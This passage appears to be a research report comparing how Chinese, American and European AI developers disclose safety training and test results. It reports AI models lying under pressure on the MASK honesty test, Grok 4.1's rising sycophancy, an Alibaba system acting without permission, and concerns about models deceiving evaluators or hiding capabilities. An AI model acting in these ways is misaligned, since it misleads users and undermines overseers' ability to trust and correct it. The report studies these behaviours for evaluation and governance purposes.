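This may explain why an independent study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), gives such a different impression. It says that R1 "has not undergone extensive safety training", and treats this as the reason R1 gave harmful responses to many unsafe prompts. DeepSeek appears to have expanded its report after releasing it, so the researchers may not have known about the 106,000 prompts. But both accounts could also be accurate, since training on a large dataset can still be brief, and "extensive" has no agreed definition.

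*DeepSeek-R1* also says that R1's reward models build on "the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline", with a similar distribution of preference pairs and prompts. V3's training may therefore have included data about harm that the earlier report didn't mention, so the omission doesn't show that V3 had no harmlessness training.

### RLHF as the method DeepSeek replaced

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mentions RLHF to explain what DeepSeek did differently. It says that tasks whose results are hard to verify traditionally rely on RLHF, and therefore on extensive human annotation. For V4, DeepSeek assembled training data guided by rubrics, or marking schemes, and had the model being trained also evaluate the answers, instead of using a conventional reward model. Reinforcement learning then improved both the model's answers and its ability to judge them. According to DeepSeek, this took only "a minimal set of diverse human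 annotations".

The warning from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues about deploying systems that people have barely observed also applies to V4, because so little annotation went into it. This doesn't show that DeepSeek observed V4 too little, because a company can save on labelling and spend more on testing.

A safety aim could have entered V4's training through the rubrics, if some of them had marked answers down for helping with harm. It could also have entered through the specialists. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models and then trained a single model to imitate them all. In simplified form, training minimised this sum:

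total loss = w₁ × D₁ + w₂ × D₂ + … + w_N × D_N

Each D measures how far the final model's predictions are from those of one specialist, and each w is the weight given to that specialist, which typically reflects its importance. If one specialist had been trained to handle dangerous requests, its weight would show how much DeepSeek valued that ability relative to, say, coding. DeepSeek gives specialists in mathematics and coding as examples, but doesn't describe a safety specialist or a safety rubric. It says that the training "largely mirrored" that of an earlier model, V3.2, so it may have carried over some safety training without describing it again.

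The evaluations in *DeepSeek-V4* are just as focused on capability. Besides the standard benchmarks, DeepSeek tested Chinese writing, web search, programming and 30 office tasks from 13 industries. For the office tasks, human annotators rated whether the model had completed the task, followed instructions, written accurately and formatted the result well. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and 52% said yes. The paper describes no comparable test or survey for harmful behaviour. The limitations it discusses at the end are a complicated architecture and stabilising techniques that DeepSeek doesn't fully understand, and the plans it lists include longer tasks and work with images or other media.

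DeepSeek described a safety reward model for R1, so it is striking that the V4 paper doesn't describe one. The company may have done less safety work on V4, or it may have done as much and left it out of a paper that is mainly about processing very long texts efficiently. In its public statement on its models and training methods, DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests, which slightly favours the second explanation. This claim is also better than the name of a technique, because it would be false if DeepSeek ran no tests. But readers can't learn anything about V4 from it without knowing whether DeepSeek tested V4, what it tested for, and what it found.

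### Alignment as style

Z.ai follows the leaders closely and openly. *GLM-5* (2026) credits Anthropic with introducing "interleaved thinking", in which a model reasons before every response and tool call. To find maths and science problems of the right difficulty, Z.ai looked for ones that its own previous model usually failed but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. The paper was therefore a natural place to mention the leaders' safety methods too.

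Z.ai says its general reinforcement learning for GLM-5 had three aims. The first was "foundational correctness", which means following instructions and avoiding factual errors, faulty logic and clumsy language. The second was emotional intelligence, by which Z.ai means empathy, insight and a natural manner. The third was quality at particular tasks, such as translation and role-playing. Before this stage, GLM-5 learned to imitate example answers in three main categories: general chat, reasoning, and coding and agent tasks. None of these aims or categories is about refusing harmful requests.

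Correctness matters somewhat to safety. As Z.ai points out, a factual error can mislead a user even when the answer is polished. But harmlessness training exists largely for cases in which a correct answer is dangerous. For example, a reward for accuracy would score a working recipe for a nerve agent above a flawed one.

*GLM-5* also uses the term "human-style alignment" fairly literally. Z.ai gave the model answers written by human experts because models trained only on model-written text tend to become verbose and formulaic. Here, as in DeepSeek's "alignment effects", alignment means producing answers that people like. AI safety researchers often use the word to mean making a system reliably pursue what people intend, so readers who assume that meaning will see safety claims in these reports that the developers probably didn't intend to make.

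### How often followers make the claim

The table shows how the developers account for their training in each report.

| Report | Technique | Stated purpose | Data about harm | Safety claim based on the technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Constitutional AI, with V3's own votes as feedback | Feedback where rules can't check answers | None described | No |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety | Helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning | 106,000 prompts with labelled responses | Yes |
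| *DeepSeek-V4* | The model judges answers by rubric, replacing RLHF's usual reward model | Feedback on tasks that are hard to verify | None described | No |
| *GLM-5* | Reinforcement learning with rules and reward models | Correctness, emotional intelligence and task quality | None described | No |

One of the four reports contains a safety claim based on a technique. In the V3 and GLM-5 reports, the developers use feedback only to improve answers, and in the V4 report, DeepSeek mentions RLHF only as the method it replaced. No developer in these reports does what critics suspect, which is to name a technique as a reason to think a model is safe while describing no data about harm.

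This is evidence against the suspicion, but it isn't very strong. Three of the reports come from one company, so they reveal little about Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax or Mistral. Companies are also unlikely to use technical reports to offer reassurance, because the readers are mostly engineers who want to know how the model works. A company hoping to impress a regulator or a bank would do it elsewhere.

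In the signalling example, every developer wrote "we align our models with RLHF", but DeepSeek and Z.ai often leave such a sentence out of their reports. Perhaps they see little to gain from it among readers who compare models on code and maths. If so, the main problem with these reports is missing information about safety, not false claims.

### Five hundred model cards

Model cards reach more people than technical reports and allow comparison across many more developers. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, as of 11 January 2026. They searched the cards for safety-related keywords from a list of risks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

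Of the 500 models, 498 had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had what the researchers call safety-specific fields. The researchers identified these fields by searching for keywords, so a card could count without a dedicated safety section. They complain that safety information is often buried in a general description. Terms about information security appeared in 288 cards, terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and terms about bias in 183.

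The number of keywords depended mainly on the developer. Model cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Documentation ranged from sparse to extensive for models from DeepSeek and Mistral, and also for the open-weight models from OpenAI, a leading laboratory. These results don't fit a simple division between careful leaders and careless followers.

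Chae and colleagues also found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many keywords its card contained. Writing about safety doesn't seem to get a model more downloads. All 500 models were already popular, though, so the study can't show whether poor documentation keeps a model from becoming popular.

A keyword in a technical report is weak evidence of what the developer did. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the words "risk", "adversarial", "security" and "RLHF" in passages that don't describe safety training or testing. "Risk" appears where DeepSeek explains that it kept some proven components to minimise the risk of a bold new architecture. "Adversarial" appears in an instruction telling the model to test its logic against "adversarial scenarios". "Security" appears in a description of the isolated environments in which DeepSeek runs code, and "RLHF" appears in a passage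 about replacing the reward model.

Keyword searches can also miss real work. A company may put a paragraph about safety in its model card and describe 106,000 labelled prompts in a separate paper. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. They found acceptable-use policies for 106 models, or 21.2% of the sample. Qwen models make up another 19.2%, so counting Alibaba's policy would have nearly doubled the figure, to 40.4%. Their decision was reasonable, since people who download a model may never see a policy that its card doesn't mention, but their figure therefore measures what users would come across rather than everything developers have written.

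Even a relevant keyword may come from a warning. Chae and colleagues criticise developers for writing general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without saying what they tested, how the model failed or what kinds of attack make it less safe. Such a disclaimer raises a model card's keyword count, although the developer claims no safeguard. It may also protect the developer from complaints.

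The researchers also point out that developers rarely disclose in model cards how other models have shaped a new one. Developers often train on text or judgments from existing models, and a new model can learn from these to refuse the same kinds of requests. A follower's model may therefore decline dangerous requests because a leader trained an earlier model to decline them. The follower could truthfully report that its model refuses, even if it did no harmlessness training of its own.

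## How much safety evaluation do they publish?

Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results, which are more informative than the name of a technique. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released a review of 857 models that came out between 2021 and 15 September 2026 from nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found a safety result for 31 of them (3.6%), The Indian Express reported, and only nine (1.1% of all models) had a result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

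### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and covered harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It accepted substantive conclusions as well as numbers, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A developer could presumably have met this standard with one sentence stating what it concluded from testing a particular model for help with biological weapons.

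General claims that a developer had safety-trained or evaluated a model didn't count. DeepSeek's public statement that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests, for example, gives no result for any particular release. The rule makes sense for measuring published evaluation, but it limits what the review can show about nominal adoption. A release without a result may come from a developer that claimed safety training or from one that claimed nothing.

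Subtracting the 31 and the 813 from the total leaves 13 releases that fit neither group. The developers of these may have made only a general claim, or published a result that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to a specific model. If the 13 include every general claim SemiAnalysis found, these companies rarely make claims without results and usually say nothing about safety. If most of the general claims are among the 813, claims without results could be common.

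Some of the published results are unflattering. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek's technical papers include a figure showing a jailbreaking rate up to three times that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek says a "risk control system" has resolved the problem. If DeepSeek cared only about appearances, it would probably have left the figure out.

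For 22 of the 31 releases, the result became available only after launch. Some of those companies may have run the test earlier and been slow to write it up. But a late result can't help anyone decide whether to use the model on its first day. And if the result is bad, the developer of an open-weight model can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

### Why 3.6% is hard to interpret

SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and it didn't extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published a test of only the largest would have a disclosure rate of 12.5%, while a company that released a single model and published the same test would have a rate of 100%. Companies also name versions and sizes differently, and SemiAnalysis warned against using these rates to rank companies on safety.

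Counting model families instead of individual releases could raise the share with a published result. If the average family had five members, the 857 releases would make up about 171 families, and at most 18% of them would have one of the 31 results. With ten members per family, the maximum would be 36%. The family sizes are invented, and the shares would be lower if several results came from the same family. At either size, most families would have no published result.

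A company's test results may not apply to a smaller or further-trained version of the model it tested, because that version can behave differently. People who use the smaller version need results for that version. But a count of model families would better show whether a company tests its models at all.

The figure is also lower because the period begins in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few people expected a research model to come with a jailbreak test. A rate for 2026 alone would better reflect current practice.

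SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches, but counting every small or experimental model from a large American company might also give a low percentage. The review therefore can't show that Chinese developers publish less than American ones.

SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how anyone counts variants, because a single model with such tests would refute it.

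### An index that compares developers across countries

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers Chinese, American and European developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on how nine companies performed on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. They used public documents and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

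Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, applying absolute standards and choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and the French developer Mistral 0.33.

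These scores reflect much more than testing. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until broad scientific consensus exists that it is safe and controllable. A company can test thoroughly and still disagree with that policy. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they agreed.

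The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on what companies publish, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The index could therefore give a company credit for invented test results, and might give none to a company that tested carefully in private. SemiAnalysis's review has the same weakness.

The grading sheets that the institute gave its experts are more useful here than the grades. They list what each company had published about dangerous-capability tests of its flagship model, and anyone can check the entries against the companies' documents.

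### What a full entry contains

The sheet on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows what these tests involve. In one, OpenAI asked the model three troubleshooting questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols transcribed by experts. Twelve people with PhDs provided a baseline, and their 80th percentile score was 36.4%. This kind of comparison gives some idea of whether a model could replace a trained scientist's practical help, which a list of refused requests can't do. OpenAI rated the model "High" but below "Critical" for biological and chemical risk.

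Meta's report on its Muse Spark model comes closest to this among the companies outside the leading three. It devotes about 19 pages to chemical and biological risks and 16 to cyberattacks. For chemical and biological risks, Meta tested the model's scientific knowledge and its ability to find faults in laboratory work and carry out scientific tasks as an agent. Because Meta ran the sensitive tests on an isolated computing cluster without external tools, it treated the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

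Meta also tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, without refusal training, which makes it possible to measure the model's knowledge as well as its refusals.

Based on the results, Meta couldn't rule out that releasing Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute substantially to one of its threat scenarios, and rated the unprotected model "high risk". It then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", which met its threshold for release. Meta rated the risk of cyberattacks as moderate after testing the model's knowledge, its performance in hacking exercises and realistic challenges, and its skill at social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access).

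Muse Spark therefore meets the main requirements for substantive adoption. But Meta set its own thresholds and judged its own safeguards. The institute's reviewers complained that Meta did not disclose thresholds and omitted tests of manipulation, and they found its safety framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment.

### The empty entries

The table compares Meta's entry with much shorter entries from four other developers. xAI's entry falls in between, with some results for Grok 4.1 but no risk rating.

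| Model | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Moderate risk | D+ |
| DeepSeek V4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | F |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details of evaluations | 43.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | F |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | F |
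| Mistral Large 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | F |

DeepSeek's own paper on V4 supports its entries, since the tests and surveys in it are all about how well the model works. GLM-5 is less clear. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai released the same version of the model that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations. This implies that Z.ai did evaluate GLM-5 for safety, though the institute found no details of how.

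Z.ai published GLM-5's score on the vulnerability test, CyberGym, in its technical report. The institute says the score "is not related to risk assessment", yet it lists CyberGym among the tests in Anthropic's assessment of the cyber risks of Claude Opus 4.7. This distinction is fair in a grade on how a company manages risk, because Anthropic drew a conclusion about risk from its tests, while Z.ai presented the score as a measure of what GLM-5 can do.

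A model that can find vulnerabilities in real software can help an attacker, so the developer's reason for testing this ability matters less to someone worried about misuse of GLM-5. Outsiders may therefore learn something about cyber risk from ordinary benchmark scores, even when the developer doesn't mention risk. They are less likely to find a substitute for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, because customers don't choose models for that ability.

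The missing tests matter more for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Z.ai's. Meta's final rating for Muse Spark depends on its safeguards, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The risk then depends on what the model can do without them, which a helpful-only test is meant to measure.

### The leaders' gaps

The three leading companies each received only a C+ for risk assessment. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model in the index. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without the model's help. Google DeepMind's entry mentions preliminary results from a laboratory trial, but the institute took some of its information about Gemini 3.1 Pro from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. SemiAnalysis did not carry results over this way when counting Chinese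 models. Judging Chinese models by SemiAnalysis's stricter rule and other models by the institute's would exaggerate the difference between them.

Almost no company has an independent body review its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and OpenAI said that external testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. The leading companies have therefore mostly published tests without the checks that set careful developers apart in the signalling example, and readers still have to trust the company.

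One reviewer thought that even the leading companies' tests could be criticised as safetywashing. They argued that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly, and promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences in the largest risks are marginal. The institute published no measurement alongside this expert's judgement, but even a long report can give a misleading impression.

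### Alibaba's two verdicts

The institute gave Alibaba an F for risk assessment, and its table has nothing for Qwen 3.5 Max on weapons or cyberattacks. But the institute praises the company for "more transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity than its peers".

The two verdicts cover separate things, misalignment propensity and dangerous capabilities. Misalignment propensity is a model's tendency to act against its users' or developer's intentions when nobody has asked it to. A company could publish a lot about how often its model deceives people or exceeds its instructions without testing the model's knowledge of pathogens.

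The praise also comes from a different section of the index, on current harms, where reviewers looked at benchmark performance and past incidents. They say that Alibaba "properly addressed" an incident in which one of its systems took actions without permission, and their praise for its transparency may partly refer to that incident. Alibaba and Z.ai each received a C- in this section, DeepSeek and Meta a D-, and Mistral an F. Overall, the index indicates that Alibaba is relatively open about how its models misbehave but has published nothing about the most dangerous things they could help people do.

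### Testing without publishing

A company may run all these tests and keep the results to itself. SemiAnalysis acknowledged this possibility, and the evidence for nominal adoption is much weaker if it's common. How much an outsider can infer from silence depends on how often companies that test also publish. If p is the share of developers that test and q is the share of those that publish, then:

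P(tested, given that nothing was published) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose half of all developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons. If nine in ten of those developers publish their results, only about 9% of the developers that publish nothing have tested, so a lack of published results is strong evidence that a developer hasn't tested. If one in ten publishes, about 47% of the developers that publish nothing have tested. That is close to the 50% an outsider would have assumed already, so a lack of published results is almost no evidence.

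The share of developers that publish safety evaluations probably differs a great deal between countries. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new model, so outsiders would have good reason to be suspicious if a company covered by the law published nothing. China has no such requirement, so there is less reason to be suspicious of a Chinese company that publishes nothing.

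The risk of helping attackers can justify withholding the details of a biological test, but it is a much weaker reason for not disclosing that the test took place. Meta published the rating it gave Muse Spark and the kinds of tests the rating was based on, and SemiAnalysis would have accepted a substantive conclusion without any numbers.

The Future of Life Institute asked all nine companies about their external testing and safety practices, so they could get credit without publishing a full report. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't respond. A company might ignore a long questionnaire from a foreign nonprofit for many reasons, so this adds only a little to the case against them.

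### What Chinese developers show the state

Chinese law provides better evidence of private testing. National rules require companies that offer generative AI services to file their algorithms, assess security before deployment, keep records of where training data came from and meet requirements on what their models refuse. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they judge compliance, so companies effectively have to follow it. Penalties for breaking the underlying rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and loss of a licence.

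A Chinese company with a public chatbot has therefore very probably tested what the chatbot refuses and reported to the authorities, even if its model card doesn't mention safety. Outsiders can learn from the registration data that a model exists. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* describes one dataset as showing "who is building what, where, and when". But a foreign business choosing a model can't tell from a registration how well the model did on the tests.

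The compulsory assessments also omit most of the topics with empty entries in the institute's table. According to the institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or defines how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the high-risk capabilities of large models, but a later article of the draft requires evaluation only for cyberattacks.

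The national AI Safety Governance Framework goes further, but only as guidance. Version 2.0 recommends regular safety testing and warns about losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlights the framework's call for an "AI safety assessment system" and says the science of measuring safety is still immature in China and elsewhere. The latest version includes the risk that models deceive evaluators or hide capabilities. According to SemiAnalysis, it still imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

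There is therefore strong reason to think that Chinese companies privately test for harmful content and refusals, since they face penalties if they do nothing. There is little reason to think they test for biological weapons or loss of control, because the law gives them no comparable incentive. They may have done so anyway, but nothing in the filing system shows it. Chinese law also can't explain Mistral's silence.

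### Tests by a state-linked institute

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, also tests some Chinese models. It released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register their models for the 2026 round, planned to test them in June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publicise results.

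CAICT, an outside body with technical expertise and links to the state, resembles the "informed outsiders" that King and Lenox recommended for the chemical industry. How it reports its findings determines what the public learns. In July 2025 it tested 15 models from three companies and anonymised most of the results. Readers could use them to judge how well Chinese models do in general, but not to choose between two models.

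Anonymity also removes much of the commercial reward for doing well. If nobody knows which model passed, the developer gains only what it learns about its own product. That can still be valuable, and a company may be more willing to submit a model if a bad result won't embarrass it.

Certificates would solve the problem of names but create others. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect to fail can opt out. A certificate is also only as informative as the published account of the tests behind it, as was true of ISO 14001 in manufacturing.

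Chinese testers occasionally publish results for named models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, published 34 evaluations of a recent DeepSeek model, which it ran without funding or special access from the company. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, describes this as an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group.

### How a developer's practice changes

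Meta ranked sixth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and fourth in the summer 2026 edition, which used evidence up to 3 June. The change in rank exaggerates Meta's improvement, because its overall grade rose only from a D to a D+ while the grades of xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. The Muse Spark report is better evidence of change, because it contains specific tests and a decision that depended on them. The index's reviewers also noted that Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations.

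It is less clear why Meta changed. Reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted after a change of leadership. The institute also notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. If Meta changed mainly because of the law, the Muse Spark report is weaker evidence that the company has become more careful, though it is an encouraging sign that disclosure rules work.

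Z.ai may be changing as well. In August 2026, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, published in the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026), ranked Z.ai's investment in interpretability (research into how models work internally) and its staged release of GLM-5.3 among the most significant safety moves by a Chinese developer so far. This is one commentator's assessment, and neither move is a published test result. But a staged release gives the company a chance to act on what it finds, and the institute's entry covers GLM-5, an older model.

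Companies can also publish less than they used to. DeepSeek reported safety tests for R1 but none in its paper on V4. Meta began to publish much more about its tests, but in the same period the institute's reviewers found that it had weakened its commitment to pause development if its models became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened theirs too.

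## What does xAI's record show?

xAI makes the Grok models and now also trades as SpaceXAI. Unlike most of the Chinese developers, it published a numerical limit that its models were supposed to meet before release, and then published scores that outsiders could compare with that limit. Its record since 2024 therefore shows how claims, documents and conduct fit together at a single company.

### From the Seoul pledge to the first model card

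At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company was to set thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable. The companies also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

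xAI met the deadline with a draft. In the version dated 10 February, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), the company left the thresholds for malicious use to a future version. A second version, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) of 20 February, has a placeholder of "X%", with 15% as an example, for a test of practical virology on which expert virologists average 22.1%. xAI said it would publish a revised framework within three months, but took six.

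xAI released Grok 4 before it had finished the framework. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported in July that the model had come out without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who directs the Center for AI Safety, responded to such criticism on X by saying that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but he gave no results.

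xAI published the results in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August. With its safeguards removed, the version of Grok 4 sold to businesses answered 60% of the text-only virology questions correctly, and the consumer version answered 71%. xAI called biology the area of highest concern and said it had added filters against requests related to biological and chemical weapons.

The model card makes Hendrycks's statement more credible, because it shows that xAI had the tests and could run them. But xAI doesn't say when it ran them, and it describes the evaluations as covering the versions "now available to our customers", so it could have run some or all of them after the release. Even if it ran every test before the release, customers had Grok 4 for about six weeks before they could read the results.

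### How xAI measures dishonesty

On the same day, xAI (2025) published the finished version of its Risk Management Framework, which set two criteria for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its "dishonesty rate" on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

MASK has 1,000 questions, and Hendrycks is one of its creators. A tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful. In an invented example, the model might be acting as a publicist for a company whose product has a known fault, and a journalist asks whether the product is safe. The tester then asks about the product separately, without the pressure, to find out what the model "believes", meaning what it answers consistently. Finally, the tester compares the answers. xAI computes:

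dishonesty rate = questions where the pressured answer contradicts a consistent belief / all questions

Suppose a model has no consistent belief on 200 of the 1,000 questions, contradicts its belief on 490, and gives a truthful or evasive answer on the other 310. Its dishonesty rate is 49%, just under the limit, even though it lied on 61% of the 800 questions where the test could detect a lie. xAI subtracts the dishonesty rate from 100% to get an honesty score, so this model would score 51%, partly because its beliefs were unstable.

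A limit of one in two is also lenient, since a model could meet it while contradicting its own beliefs on 499 questions out of 1,000. More fundamentally, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the risk xAI was using it to limit. A model that lies for a client when told to is following instructions. People worried about loss of control fear a model that deceives its own developer in pursuit of some other goal, and such a model might do very well on MASK.

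### Could the threshold have stopped a release?

Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 43%. xAI published the threshold and this score on the same day, when Grok 4 was already on sale, so the threshold could have affected later models but not Grok 4's release.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers a coding model, is dated six days after the framework. According to Stein-Perlman's post, the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%, and xAI released it anyway and gave reasons. Grok 4 Fast followed in September. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a summary on its cloud service, gives that model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't.

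Grok 4.1 followed in November. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 49% with reasoning and 46% without. These rates meet the criterion, but if the model had contradicted itself on roughly ten more questions with reasoning turned on, it would have failed. Treating the questions as a random sample, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The true rate could plausibly lie between 46% and 52%, so the test couldn't show that Grok 4.1 met the threshold. xAI wrote that training for honesty had reduced the model's lying. Both rates were higher than Grok 4's, so xAI was presumably comparing the model with itself before that training. Sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's mistaken answer, rose from 7% in Grok 4 to 19% in Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without.

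xAI had also been serving preliminary builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users from 1 to 14 November, before the date on the card. It may have tested those builds first. But during the two weeks when it was comparing users' preferences for the new and old models, the public had no safety results for the new one.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
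| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

The later rates are far lower, but xAI changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes its version of the test as modified and suggests that the model may have improved because it follows instructions better. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role. That correction is sensible, because playing a role isn't lying, but it means the new rates can't be compared with the old limit. If xAI scored one model by both methods, readers could see how much of the fall came from greater honesty and how much from the change in grading.

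### Thresholds and release decisions

xAI had left itself room to release a model that failed. In its August framework it said it would "balance various factors" when deciding on deployment, and that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a particular benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might give to trusted parties because defenders would gain more than attackers. This is a reasonable exception for a restricted release, but the wording is broad enough to cover almost any release.

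The summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute makes the same criticism. Its reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to its deployment decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The release of Grok Code Fast 1 supports this finding. The reviewers also found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, such as the lack of data on whether its models could carry out AI research.

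The reviewers used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, when a framework xAI (2025) had published in December was in force. In it, xAI kept the limit of 1 in 2 on dishonesty and said the framework complied with California's SB 53. xAI (2026) replaced that framework on 30 June. The company now says it will release a model publicly only if it judges the risks acceptable, but the new framework contains no limit on dishonesty and no other numerical threshold.

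On paper, this answers the reviewers' main complaint, since xAI must now make a decision about risk before each release. But it also removes the figures outsiders could have used to dispute that decision. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Grok 4.6 answered 67.4% of the virology questions correctly, but the June framework doesn't include a maximum acceptable score. xAI may have set one privately.

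The Grok 4.6 card does include tests of AI research. An earlier version of the model proposed seven changes to speed up the software that runs Grok, and xAI adopted three. xAI presents this kind of progress as a goal and doesn't discuss the reviewers' concern that a model able to improve its own successors could become harder to control.

### The claim about stolen models

In both 2025 frameworks, xAI also said its security was "sufficient" to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. A thief could remove the model's safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

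Stein-Perlman called the claim very implausible and noted that xAI had not justified it. Non-state actors include organised criminals who have money and skilled hackers, so the claim is much stronger than it may sound. He had no inside evidence that xAI's security was weak, but he argued that a company making such a strong claim should support it. He applied the same test to leading companies, and called it dubious, for example, that Anthropic's security standard excluded many insiders.

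By December, xAI had added details such as encryption and limits on which employees could access the parameters. The June 2026 framework replaces the claim about non-state actors with a promise to maintain a "Security Goal" that covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers. It also refers to a US government security standard and to SOC 2 Type II, an outside audit of a company's controls. xAI doesn't say why it changed the wording. The new version claims less about what xAI's security has achieved, but gives a customer or regulator something specific to ask for.

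### What the tests show about the testing

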